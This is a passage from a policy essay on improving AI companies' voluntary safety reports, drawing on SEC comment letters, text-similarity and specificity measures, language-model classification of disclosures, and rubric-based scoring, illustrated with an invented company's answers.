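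Participation seems to have grown. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete version 2.0 by the day after its launch, and the new form drew more reports between June and September than version 1 did in all of 2025. The simpler format may be part of the reason, but recruitment probably contributed too, because the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris under the French presidency of the G7 and many of the pledges came from French organisations.

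Tick-box answers are less comparable than they look. Companies with very different practices can tick the same box, and the options to answer in general terms or leave rows blank make comparison harder still. These options are reasonable because a ten-person firm cannot fill in four cybersecurity lists the way Microsoft can, but they are open to every company.

A compromise would be to ask everyone a short set of yes-or-no questions and have developers of the most capable models complete a second, more demanding part. Policymakers would get statistics from a wide group, and customers and researchers would get detail about the companies that most need scrutiny. If the scheme is voluntary, some of those companies might drop out, and an organiser that cares most about them may have to accept fewer reports or push for a legal requirement.

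### Choosing a format

The choice depends mainly on whether the organiser can write out the possible answers in advance and whether anyone will check them.

| What the organiser wants to know | Format | Use it only if |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company does something | Yes or no for each item, or "does not apply" with a reason | Companies are likely to answer differently |
| How much, when or who | A field for a number, date or name | Companies keep a record of it |
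| How or why something happened, or what the organiser did not foresee | A short text box about one model or event | Someone will read the answers |
| Whether a claim is true | A document and page number next to the claim | Someone will open the document |
| Which minor details apply, such as the standards a company follows | Select-all list | A blank does not need to mean "no" |

For copyright, an organiser could start with a yes-or-no question about whether the company used its own crawler to collect training data for its latest model. A company that answers yes would name the crawler, give the dates it ran, and link to the page that tells website owners how to block it. A short text box would cover data from other sources. The company could answer all of this without taking a position on fair use.

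## What do SEC comment letters teach about follow-up questions?

Even a good form will get vague answers from some companies, and the organiser must either accept them or write back. SEC staff have been writing back to companies about their filings since at least the 1990s. In their letters about AI, they repeatedly ask a few kinds of question that an AI reporting body could reuse. Researchers have found that companies change their filings after a letter, but the evidence that the text gets longer is stronger than the evidence that it gets more specific.

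### From filing to published letter

At least once every three years, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance has to review every company that files reports with it. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the division reviews many companies more often and does not reveal how it chooses them. Staff may review the whole filing, only the financial statements and the discussion of them, or only one issue. They work in offices organised by industry, so someone reviewing a software company has probably read its competitors' filings.

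Many reviews end without a letter. When staff do write, they may ask the company to explain something, amend the filing, or write something different in future filings. They include their names and phone numbers in the letter, so a company that doesn't understand a comment can call and ask what it is for. Many of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed about the Hiroshima form were also unsure what its questions were for.

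Companies normally reply to SEC comment letters within ten days, according to *The Effect of a Risk Securities Exchange Commission Comment Letter* (Papa, Rossi and colleagues, 2024). The company answers each comment and may defend its text instead of changing it. An explanation often settles the matter. If it doesn't, SEC staff write again, and a company that disagrees can ask more senior officials to reconsider. Once the company has resolved every comment on an annual report, the SEC sends a letter confirming the review is over. From 2019 to 2023, reviews took about 48 days on average, and about 77% finished within 60 days, according to Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*.

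The SEC publishes the letters and replies on EDGAR, its public database of filings, no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. It began doing so in May 2005 with a minimum wait of 45 days, which it shortened in 2012 (SEC (2011)). It sometimes keeps a reply private. The company remains responsible for the completeness and accuracy of its filing, and the SEC warns that a review does not guarantee either.

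SEC staff have more leverage when a company wants to sell new shares, because the company has to resolve their comments before the sale can go ahead. If the documents are bad enough, staff can put off the review until the company fixes them, as the SEC explains in *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018). The organiser of an AI questionnaire could likewise put off reviewing a form full of links and slogans until the respondent fixes it, instead of writing twenty separate comments on it.

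### What SEC staff asked about AI

*SEC Comment Letter Trend*, by Mogilevich, Ho and Bee of the law firm Orrick, examines a sample of 92 comments about AI that SEC staff sent to 56 companies between 2021 and October 2024. The companies came from industries including software, medicine, real estate and retail.

| What SEC staff raised | Share of the 92 comments |
|---|---|
| How the company uses AI, or intends to, and what the risks are | about 61% |
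| Claims without support or qualification | about 30% |
| Definitions of AI and related terms | 17% |
| Whether AI is material to investors | around 10% |
| Other subjects, such as sources of data and who built the model | 34% |

The shares add up to 152% because Mogilevich and colleagues put some comments in more than one category. For example, staff asked one company to define "artificial intelligence" and to report how far it had got in developing its product, so the request concerned both its terminology and what it actually had. Vague claims often have several faults at once, since a company that hasn't defined its terms usually hasn't explained what its product does either.

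In comments on materiality, SEC staff told one company, which had written that demand for AI would drive its growth, to discuss AI more fully, including the obstacles to its adoption. They asked another why it had listed several AI programmes at all, given how early they were and how little it disclosed about them. The reader of an AI questionnaire could similarly question padded answers as well as thin ones.

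The sample shows what staff asked but not how often they object, because Mogilevich and colleagues do not report how many AI passages staff read and accepted without comment. They also removed the companies' names, so a reader cannot look up the replies or see how the companies revised their text.

### Six questions that work on other forms

Most of the comments that Mogilevich and colleagues quote follow one of six patterns, none of which depends on securities law. The table applies these patterns to Answer A from Brackwater, the invented company: "Safety is at the heart of everything we do at Brackwater. We test our models rigorously and release them only when we are confident that they are ready."

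| Pattern | Words of SEC staff | Follow-up to Answer A (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief is this? | "clarify whose belief this statement reflects" | Who was confident that Heron 3 was ready? Give the person's job title and the date. |
| What is its basis? | "explain the basis for the belief" | Which test results made that person confident? |
| Is this current or planned? | "distinguish current technological capabilities from future aspirational capabilities" | Did you test every model you released in the past year this way? If not, which ones did you leave out? |
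| How do two statements fit together? | "Please reconcile." | Your blog announced Heron 2 four days after its training ended. How did you test it rigorously in that time? |
| How much? | "the types and quantities of data you used" | How many attempts did testers make to cause harmful behaviour, and how many succeeded? |
| What does the word mean? | "provide your definition" | What test result would have made Heron 3 not "ready"? |

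Asking a company to reconcile two of its own statements is often the most effective follow-up, because the organiser needs no inside information and the company cannot easily dismiss them. SEC staff asked this of a company that said its software did not rely on large historical data sets and, in the next sentence, described algorithms that used historical information. From 2004 to 2019, the staff increasingly quoted companies' conference calls in comments on annual reports, according to Li's *The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure*. An AI reporting body could draw on system cards, blog posts, job adverts and interviews with executives.

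The staff's phrasing is worth copying too. They asked one company to clarify, "if true", that the products it described did not exist yet. Without "if true", a company might adopt the suggested sentence because it came from the regulator. They told another company to support its claims "or otherwise revise", which lets it delete them. Deletion is reasonable in a filing, since investors no longer see an unsupported statement. On a questionnaire it would leave a blank, so the organiser should publish the original answer beside the revised one.

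One round may not be enough. Suppose Brackwater sends this reply to the questions about who was confident and why:

> Reply (invented). Our safety team was confident in Heron 3 because it performed well in extensive testing by internal and external experts.

Brackwater has replaced "we" with a team and "rigorously" with "extensive", so the reader has learned almost nothing. The organiser can now follow up on the new words by asking which external experts took part, on what dates, and what score counted as performing well. After two rounds, Brackwater would have supplied most of the facts in Answer D or admitted that it never set a limit. If it repeated the same sentence, the published exchange would show that it had avoided the question twice.

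Many of these follow-ups would be unnecessary if the form had asked for names, dates and counts, as the eight rewritten questions about testing do. If staff have to send the same question to most companies, it belongs on the form. Letters are better for what the organiser couldn't foresee, such as a contradiction between two documents or a new technical term.

### Do companies change their filings?

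Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* that about 17% of the comment letter cases they studied led companies to amend their filings. In the letters about risk that Papa and colleagues read, SEC staff mainly asked for changes to future reports, so researchers usually look for the effect in the next annual report.

Papa and colleagues compared 208 companies that received a letter about their risk disclosures between 2012 and 2016 with 197 similar companies that did not. The recipients' average risk section grew from 8,239 words to 9,040, but the other companies' sections also grew, from 7,787 to 8,441, so most of the increase would probably have happened anyway. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers attributed about 293 extra words to the letter, less than 4% of a typical risk section. Without the adjustments, the difference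 was about half as large and could easily have been chance.

Financial analysts also forecast the recipients' earnings a little more accurately after the letters, but the added words did not explain the improvement. Papa and colleagues suggest that the new text may have been too generic to help. Their study measured only length, so it can't show whether companies replaced vague sentences with precise ones. A company that answered a letter well by cutting a page of boilerplate would appear to have disclosed less.

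The closest parallel to AI is climate change, another subject on which the SEC began questioning companies before it had settled rules. *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Cong, Li and colleagues) studied letters from 2021 and 2022 using a list of two-word phrases related to climate. Companies disclosed more about climate risk in later 10-Ks. The increase was larger for companies more exposed to climate change and for those whose share price fell further when the SEC published the correspondence. Counting phrases can show that a company wrote more about a subject, but it is a weak test of whether the company wrote anything checkable.

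### Do other companies learn from the letters?

The best evidence on specificity comes from companies that received no letter. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied how these companies changed their risk-factor disclosures after the SEC commented on another company's. They changed their text more if SEC staff had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. After a letter to the industry leader, they also added more text specific to their own business, measured as what remained after removing wording common to the industry or to companies in general.

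Companies that became more specific were then less likely to receive a comment about risk themselves. This seems to conflict with Cazier and colleagues' finding that companies using their industry's standard phrases were slightly less likely to get a letter. Both could be right if staff usually accept an industry's standard text but scrutinize it more after challenging the leader over it. Neither study tested this.

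Auditors can also spread the lessons of SEC comment letters. Bills and colleagues found that letters affected what other clients of the same audit office disclosed about goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of that business's identifiable assets. Lawyers and consultants who help several companies with AI questionnaires might do the same.

These findings suggest that a small organisation should write first to the best-known companies and publish the exchange quickly. There are only a few dozen Hiroshima reports, so every participant could read a letter to Microsoft or OpenAI in ten minutes and see which answers the organiser would no longer accept.

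### Does publication make the difference?

The SEC announced in 2004 that it would start publishing its comment letters, which let researchers compare public letters with private ones. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal did this using letters about 10-Ks from 1998 to 2013, obtaining the private ones through freedom of information requests. They summarise their study in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

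One study measured how strongly each company's share price responded to earnings announcements in the 360 days before and after a review began. A stronger response suggests that investors found the figures more informative. The response rose by about 10% after public reviews and did not change much after private ones. After public reviews, companies also had to correct their accounts less often and wrote longer explanations in their filings.

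The effect was stronger for companies with committed long-term institutional investors and for letters that raised more substantial issues, as one would expect if investors read the letters and put pressure on managers. But the public reviews came later than the private ones, so other changes in regulation or at the SEC could explain part of the difference. For instance, Duro and colleagues found that after 2004 the letters became shorter and more supervisors worked on them. The main result also concerns earnings figures, and might not carry over to descriptions of how a company tests its products.

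### Costs and routine replies

Replying to a letter takes time, and companies may have to pay for outside help. Li's research review, *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters*, lists unintended effects that include higher audit fees and more trading by company insiders, who can know about a letter before the public does.

The questions also take up the regulator's time. Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020) studied letters in which SEC staff asked about business with countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. When staff raised this subject, they were less likely to comment on accounting at all and more likely to miss an accounting error. The researchers did not find this pattern for questions about other risks, so it may be specific to this subject. Still, a reviewer with a few hours for each report should probably choose five important questions rather than send thirty.

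Companies can learn to answer comment letters without telling readers much. The Shanghai Stock Exchange sends letters modelled on the American ones, and Zhang (2021) examined those from 2013 to 2018. Companies changed their disclosures point by point in response, but investors were not significantly better informed. Zhang concludes that companies' incentives matter more than enforcement. The Chinese and American markets differ a lot, so this doesn't show that SEC letters fail in the same way, but it is a reason not to judge a letter successful just because the company answered every point.

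Some companies agree to a change and then don't make it. Audit Analytics' *SEC Comment Letters Every Analyst Should Read* identified six cases in which SEC staff noticed that a later filing didn't match what the company had told them. These are only the cases that staff caught, so there may be more. An AI reporting body could guard against this with little effort by listing each company's promises at the top of that company's next form.

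### Where the practice stands in 2026

SEC staff still send comment letters, though fewer than a decade ago. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (Jenkins, 2026) reports counts by the research firm Ideagen/Audit Analytics of the exchanges that staff started about companies' regular reports: 1,485 in 2016, 545 in 2021, 1,074 in 2023 and 975 in 2024. The 2025 count was still incomplete in early March 2026, at 423. SEC staff said at a 2026 conference that publication was running about five months behind, according to PLI's *SEC Comment Letter Posting News*.

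The SEC has no disclosure rules specifically about AI (Mayer Brown, *Market Trends 2025/26*, 2026). Staff question companies' statements about AI under the general rules, and the SEC has also brought enforcement cases over false statements. Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, writes that in 2025 staff were still sending companies targeted comments about how they described their AI.

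The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises it on investors' interests, wanted to go further. On 4 December 2025 it voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend new disclosures about AI, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). A company would define what it means by AI, disclose how its board oversees AI, if it does, and report separately on how AI affects its internal operations and its customers, where those effects are material, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee called current disclosures uneven and inconsistent, and cited a figure that only 15% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 disclose anything about board oversight of AI.

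The committee was in effect asking the SEC to ask every company some of the questions that its staff already ask a few. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, SEC Chair Atkins (2025) argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose how AI affects them if the effect is material, and urged the SEC to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements" for every new development. Crowell & Moring thought the SEC was unlikely to act on the recommendation. In July 2026, Atkins similarly described his aim for the wider disclosure rules as obtaining material information without "overly prescriptive line-item requirements" (*Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*).

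Atkins has a point that a fixed list can produce answers from companies with nothing to report, as Dyer and colleagues found for risk factors. Comment letters avoid this because staff can tailor them to the company. But they reach only the companies that staff select, and they don't give readers the same facts about every company. An investor who wants to know which boards oversee AI would need the committee's approach.

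### What an AI reporting body would need

Following up on reports would not take many staff. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026. If a reviewer spent two days reading each report and writing questions, and another day on the reply, all 31 would take 93 working days, less than half a year's work for one person. With 500 reports, it would take about seven people working for a year. These times are guesses, and finding people with the right expertise would be harder than finding the time. Reviewers have to know enough about testing AI models to notice when a company gives a score without its total, which makes the score meaningless, or describes a test of a different model.

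The OECD does not assess the substance of answers, but it could still ask follow-up questions. A reviewer can ask who was confident and why without deciding whether the confidence was justified. Similarly, SEC staff challenge unclear text but do not vouch for the result. The OECD already reserves the right to request supporting information. It already checks whether a company has answered each question, but it would also have to check whether the answer contains what the question asked for.

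The OECD has little power to make companies answer follow-up questions. A company that ignores the SEC risks more frequent reviews and, at worst, an enforcement case. The OECD could hold back a report until the company replies, much as the SEC can hold up a share sale, but participation is voluntary, so the company could withdraw. Publishing the report with "no reply to our question of 3 November" beside the company's original answer would be gentler and probably more useful to readers. The EU's AI Office has more power because the law requires companies to respond to its requests.

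Publication may be the most important of the three. Duro and colleagues found no clear effect from private letters, even though the letters came from a regulator with full legal powers. They did not study publicity without legal power, so their evidence doesn't show whether a voluntary scheme would get results by publishing its questions. The OECD could test this cheaply by choosing half of its next batch of reports at random, sending each of those companies three follow-up questions, and publishing the replies. It could then compare the two groups' reports the following year, although companies that had received no questions might also improve after reading the published replies.

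A body that questions AI developers should keep some answers private, as the SEC does, but publish the rest quickly. A five-month delay matters more for AI than for most company accounts, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the exchange.

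## How can generic and copied text be detected?

When an organiser can send each company only a few follow-up questions, software can help choose which answers to question by finding wording that other companies also use, text from the company's previous report, and answers with few names, dates or figures. Accounting researchers have used similar counts on company filings for years. The counts are easy to compute, and anyone with the same reports can repeat them, but a company can score well without saying anything useful or true.

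### Counting phrases, names and numbers

Dyer and colleagues, who found that low-risk companies wrote the most generic risk warnings, used five measures that would also work on an AI questionnaire. The last column shows the typical values in the 75,991 annual reports they studied, from 1996 to 2013.

| Measure | What the researchers counted | Median 10-K |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with at least one four-word phrase that 75% or more of companies used that year | 29% of words |
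| Stickiness | Words in sentences with at least one eight-word phrase from the company's previous 10-K | 67% of words |
| Redundancy | Words in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the same report | 6% of words |
| Specificity | Names of people, places and organisations, plus dates, times, percentages and amounts of money | 51 per 1,000 words |
| Hard information | Numbers, leaving out dates, section numbers and the like | 18 per 1,000 words |

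The researchers used named entity recognition to find the names. In this method, a program trained on labelled text marks the words that belong to a name, date or amount.

Boilerplate and stickiness are totals of whole sentences, so one common phrase adds every word in its sentence. Most 10-Ks probably contain the phrase "as a result of". A company that wrote "As a result of the fire at our Leeds plant on 3 May, we lost £4 million" would add 17 words to its boilerplate, even though the sentence gives a place, a date and an amount. Looking at boilerplate and specificity together is therefore safer.

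The redundancy measure has the opposite problem because it counts only exact matches. Changing one word in a repeated sentence hides the repetition, so Dyer and colleagues think their figure is almost certainly too low. The measure would still have caught the first answer in Microsoft's Hiroshima report, which contains the same paragraph twice.

Stickiness measures only the text a company repeats from its own previous report. Brackwater, the invented company, copied Answer B from its policy page, so an organiser would miss the copying unless it also compared answers with the company's website.

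### Comparing whole texts

Cosine similarity is a single score for how alike two texts are. A program counts how often each word occurs in each text. If word *i* occurs *a*ᵢ times in the first text and *b*ᵢ times in the second, the similarity is:

Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ ÷ (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two texts' word counts is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. The sentences "Our red team tests every model before release" and "Our red team tests no model before release" each have eight different words and share seven, so their score is 7 ÷ (√8 × √8), or 0.88, even though they contradict each other.

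Researchers can apply the same formula to short phrases instead of single words. Each of these sentences contains four overlapping five-word phrases, and all four include the word that changed, so the score drops to 0. In a long report, the same edit would change only five phrases and barely lower the score. A high score between two years' reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

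Common words such as "the" make any two texts look alike. The usual remedy is TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count by log(*N* ÷ *n*), where *N* is the number of reports and *n* is the number that contain the word. If all 25 first-round Hiroshima reports contain "safety", its weight is log 1, or zero. A word that appears in only one report gets the highest weight.

### What happened to company filings

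The median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. Dyer and colleagues found that the number of boilerplate words and the number of sticky words each tripled over the same period, while words in redundant sentences rose from about 800 to almost 3,300. After allowing for differences in companies' size, debt, losses and other factors, they also found that the number of names and figures per 1,000 words fell by about 0.74 a year, or 12.5 over the whole period.

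The researchers used a program that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. Three of its 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the growth in length: the current value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. Regulators had introduced new requirements on all three. The same topics explained much of the rise in boilerplate and repetition.

Dyer and colleagues did not test whether the longer reports were less informative. If a company adds ten new dates and five pages of general warnings to its report, its specificity score can fall even though the report contains more facts.

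### Do investors react to specific text?

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) applied the specificity measure to annual reports from 2006 to 2011 and linked specific risk factors with more trading and better forecasts by analysts. It found that companies added specific words over this period, but more slowly than they added other text. Hope, Hu and Lu then looked at how far each company's share price moved, in either direction, in the three days around the filing.

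Prices also moved more when risk factors were more specific, as one would expect if investors had learned something. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of price movement, compared with an average of 4%, and with about 2% more trading. Dates and amounts of money mattered most. Names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect on price movements by themselves, which is another reason for a questionnaire to ask for dates and quantities.

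Companies that write specifically might differ from others in ways that also move share prices. To check this, Hope and colleagues applied each company's 2006 specificity score to the years 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factors in 10-Ks. The link between specificity and price movements disappeared, so a lasting trait of the companies probably does not explain it.

They also studied analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which requires its analysts to estimate what a share will be worth if things go well, badly or as expected. A wide gap between the good and bad estimates shows that the analyst is unsure. The sample was 627 observations of companies whose risk factors were in either the most specific or the least specific fifth. A wide gap helped predict a surprise in the share price over the next year only for the most specific fifth, so analysts seem to have judged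 those companies' risks better.

These results may not carry over to AI developers. When Hope and colleagues split companies by whether they reported research and development spending, they found that specificity was linked to price movements and trading only among companies that reported none. AI developers spend heavily on research, and investors may already assume that such companies leave out whatever would help a competitor.

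Share prices also don't measure what an individual reader understands. Hope and colleagues did ask accounting students to rate 95 sets of risk factors from 1 (not specific at all) to 5 (very specific). The correlation between the 94 ratings they received and the software's scores was 0.51, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Disagreement between students probably explains some of the rest. An organiser could separately test whether specific answers make readers trust a company too much by giving some readers Brackwater's Answer C and others Answer D, asking how much they trust the company, and then telling them which claims an outsider could check.

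### Scoring Brackwater's answers

Short answers are easy to score by hand. The table gives the two rates for Brackwater's four answers about testing. Each mention of a name counts, and "3 to 21 February" counts as one date. Heron 3 and Gauntlet don't count because product names are not among the categories. For hard information, only numbers written in digits count.

| Answer | Words | Names, dates and amounts | Specificity per 1,000 words | Numbers | Hard information per 1,000 words |
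|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("We test our models rigorously") | 28 | 1 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| B (copied from the policy page) | 29 | 1 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| C (internal red team) | 56 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 54 |
| D (outside test of Heron 3) | 106 | 12 | 113 | 7 | 66 |

Answer D correctly ranks first on both measures. But on specificity, the empty Answer A scores higher than Answer C, which no other company could have written. Answer A gets its only point for the word "Brackwater". Answer C gets nothing for its 4,000 attack prompts because they are neither money nor a percentage. If the software mistook Gauntlet for an organisation and "three weeks" for a date, C would score the same as A. An organiser should at least exclude the company's own name from the specificity score and include counts of people, tests and hours.

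The hard information score also depends on small choices about what to count. Answer C has three more numbers written as words (eleven, three and nine), and counting them would double its score to 107, well ahead of D's. Padding can lower specificity too. If Brackwater pasted Answers A and B below Answer D, the answer's specificity would fall from 113 to 86 although nothing had been removed. Publishing the number of facts alongside the rate would help.

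Neither measure can detect a lie. Answer D would score the same if Brackwater had never hired Pellam and had made up every figure. Hope and colleagues assume that companies may withhold details but do not make false statements, which is a much safer assumption for a 10-K than for a voluntary form. The measures also can't separate relevant figures from irrelevant ones. Microsoft's count of the stars on its testing tool would raise its hard-information score as much as a failure rate would.

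### The trouble with 25 reports

The boilerplate measure needs many reports to work well. Dyer and colleagues had about 4,200 filings a year on average, so a phrase had to appear in more than 3,000 of them to meet the 75% threshold. With 25 Hiroshima reports, the threshold is 19 reports. Suppose exactly 19 companies use the phrase "across the AI lifecycle". If one more company submits a report without it, the share drops to 73%, and every sentence containing the phrase stops counting as boilerplate in all 19 reports, even though their text hasn't changed.

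The reports are also much shorter than 10-Ks, so fewer phrases will reach any given threshold. Those that do may come from the form, since companies often repeat a question in their answer and many will write out the full name of the code of conduct. An organiser should remove the wording of the questions before counting phrases.

With so few reports, it makes more sense to compare answers to the same question in pairs. Twenty-five answers make 300 pairs, which a program can rank by cosine similarity or by their longest shared phrase. A person can then read the top ten and decide whether the companies follow the same standard, hired the same consultant or copied each other. This method needs no similarity threshold, and the person judges the sentences themselves instead of a percentage.

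### Old wording and changed practice

Repeated text can be a sign that a company has nothing new to report. Tucker, Smelcer and Xia argue this in *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), based on 23,828 documents that US mutual funds filed between 2011 and 2022. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and other assets, have to describe their strategy and main risks in a prospectus. Funds reused about 80% of the wording in those sections from the previous year.

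The three researchers then looked at the 5% of funds whose strategy sections had changed most in a given year. Those funds made the largest changes to their mix of shares, debt, cash and other holdings, while funds that kept their wording tended to keep their investments. The researchers suggest that this is because new wording is expensive. Lawyers, compliance staff and independent directors all have to approve it, and the SEC may ask about it, so a fund rewrites the section only when the old description no longer fits.

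Tucker, Smelcer and Xia suggest that the SEC look for funds whose strategy sections have stayed the same for five years or more, and for funds that rewrote their strategy but not their risks. Both checks would work on an AI questionnaire. If Brackwater released a much more capable model and submitted the same paragraph about testing, the organiser could ask whether the tests had really stayed the same. If it described a new product for hospitals but left its list of risks alone, the organiser could ask why. The organiser could also question a paragraph that changed without an obvious reason.

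The fund researchers also found that funds from the same firm share a "house language". Vanguard's share funds, for example, are worded more like each other than like Fidelity's. Funds that invest in cryptocurrency reuse less text, because the vocabulary and the rules are still developing. AI governance is also new, so companies have had little time to settle on standard terms. Identical sentences in two companies' reports are therefore more likely to come from a shared drafter or from one company copying the other.

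### Text that a language model wrote

A language model can reword a paragraph in seconds, which makes phrase matching much easier to beat. Here is the second sentence of Answer B again, followed by an invented paraphrase:

> Our teams may use internal and external red-teaming, as appropriate, and relevant stakeholders review the results before deployment.

> Where suitable, in-house or outside specialists might probe a system for weaknesses, and the right people consider what they find ahead of launch.

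The paraphrase is just as vague and adds no facts. But the two sentences share no two-word phrase, so the paraphrase would not count as sticky. Their cosine similarity is 3 ÷ (√20 × √23), or 0.14, and all of it comes from "and" and "the". An organiser that relied on these scores would think Brackwater had written a new answer.

Easy rewording also weakens the argument from the fund prospectuses, which depends on changes being expensive. Lawyers still have to approve new text, but a company that asks a language model to reword last year's report may change hundreds of sentences without changing any practice.

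Companies seem to be using language models to draft their risk warnings. Redigolo and Marcarini studied more than five million sentences from US companies' risk factors between 2019 and 2024, and Redigolo summarises the results in Esade's *When AI writes risk*. AI-generated sentences became 38% more common after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Risk sections with more AI-written text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. After these filings, investors traded less and share prices reacted less.

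The 38% figure is hard to interpret. Few companies can have drafted filings with a language model before ChatGPT, so most of the sentences the researchers' method labelled as AI-generated in the earlier years were probably written by people. If the method kept making this mistake at the same rate, people would also have written about 100 of every 138 sentences it flagged after the launch. AI drafting may also not be the cause of the weaker market reactions, because a company with nothing new to report has more reason to leave the drafting to a machine.

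Research on earnings calls, in which managers present company results to analysts by telephone, has produced mixed findings. *More Than Human* looked for AI-generated language in calls from 2015 to 2024. Companies that used more of it had larger share-price responses to their results and more accurate analyst forecasts. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors tended to use less of it. Irons (2025), in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, used two commercial detection tools and found that the tone of AI-like text was less closely linked to share prices than the tone of other text.

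These findings don't necessarily conflict with Redigolo and Marcarini's, since a model might well improve a rambling speech and still remove the useful details from a list of risks. An organiser would probably be wrong to penalise answers just because AI wrote them. Using a model to turn Brackwater's test records into clear sentences does no harm, and a small company without a policy team may need the help.

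Irons also found that AI-like text became more common in managers' prepared remarks after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, but not in their answers to analysts' questions. A short call with the person who ran the tests could therefore usefully supplement a written form.

### Using a language model as the reader

Language models can also help with checking, since they can match sentences that have the same meaning but different wording. The best evidence on how accurately they classify text about AI comes from Jaworski and Sutton, who used Google's Gemini 3 Flash on British annual reports and compared its labels with a person's on 474 passages. Precision is the share of the passages a model flags that belong in the category, and recall is the share of the passages in the category that it flags.

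| Label | Passages that belong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a risk | 101 | 97% | 82% |
| The company's own use of AI | 147 | 97% | 57% |
| A named or unnamed AI supplier | 33 | 91% | 67% |

The model found about 98 of the 101 passages on risk and wrongly flagged about 22 others. It found nearly all the passages on companies' own use of AI, but about four in ten of those it flagged were wrong. It also labelled 40 passages as describing actual harm from AI, and all 40 labels were wrong.

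Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. One person labelled the passages, then reviewed only those where the model disagreed and chose the label that seemed right. Any mistakes the person and the model shared therefore went uncorrected. The passages also came only from large companies.

Jaworski and Sutton give no error rate for the rating that matters most here, which classes a passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. The rating also has a weakness, because a passage can be classed as substantive for naming a system, and a company that mentions its AI supplier has usually named one. They rated 64.5% of the 2025 reports that mention an AI supplier as substantive on that subject, compared with 10.4% of those that mention AI risk. A questionnaire answer such as "we use tools from Microsoft" could get the top rating in the same way.

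It is safer to have the model extract facts than to have it give a rating. The organiser could tell it to quote every date, quantity, person and outside organisation in the answer, and to state what each quantity is out of. For Answer C, the model should return 4,000 attack prompts and no failures, which leads to a follow-up question. A person can check the quotations against the answer in a minute, whereas a rating of "moderate" gives them nothing to check. To find disguised copying, the model could list the facts that differ between this year's answer and last year's. For Answer B and its paraphrase, the list should be empty.

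Nobody seems to have tested these instructions on AI questionnaires. Companies may also learn to tailor their answers to the model. Investors already use language models to compare filings from different years, and Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft their filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. An organiser could make this harder by using more than one model and changing the instructions from year to year.

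*Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) used ChatGPT to summarise company filings and proposed a measure of how bloated a filing was. It reported that companies with bloated filings had less efficient share prices. The researchers withdrew the paper in October 2025 because one of them had been unable to replicate the key results. An organiser that uses a language model should keep the exact instructions, the model version and every output, so that a company can dispute a finding and someone else can repeat the work.

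The OECD still receives few enough reports that one person can read every written answer. Software would be more useful for tasks people do badly, such as finding a sentence that also appeared in another company's report 200 answers earlier.

With several hundred reports, the organiser would need software to choose which answers to read. Someone should also read a random sample of the answers the software did not flag, because reading only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not the vague answers the software missed.

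## How can answers be scored fairly?

People who read many reports often want to score them, to help customers compare suppliers or to see whether answers have improved since last year. A score is fair if a second careful reader would give the same one and the company can understand and dispute it. Both conditions depend on a rubric, a written scale that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each score.

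### A scale that respondents never see

Economists have been grading organisations on their answers to open questions for more than twenty years. In the World Management Survey, an interviewer spends about 45 minutes on the phone with a middle manager, such as the head of a factory or hospital department, discussing how the place runs. The survey has covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021).

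In the World Management Survey, the interviewer opens each topic with a broad question, such as how the manager monitors production, then asks follow-up questions until the answer is clear enough to score. The survey's *Overview of Management Questions across Sectors* (2010) includes the follow-ups "How long has this practice been in place?" and "Can you give me specific examples?" Both would work unchanged in an interview with an AI company.

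The interviewer then scores the topic from 1 to 5 using a grid. *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) describes the two ends of the scale for monitoring. A factory scores 1 if its measures don't show directly whether the business is meeting its goals and it leaves some processes untracked. It scores 5 if it tracks performance continuously and keeps all its staff informed. Survey designers call these descriptions anchors, and without them two graders could easily give the same answer different scores.

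Managers don't know that the interviewers are scoring them, so they can't aim for a 5. The interviewers know only the firm's name, telephone number and industry, so its profits can't influence their scores. The organiser of an AI questionnaire could copy some of this method by removing company names before grading, although any mention of GPT-4o would identify OpenAI.

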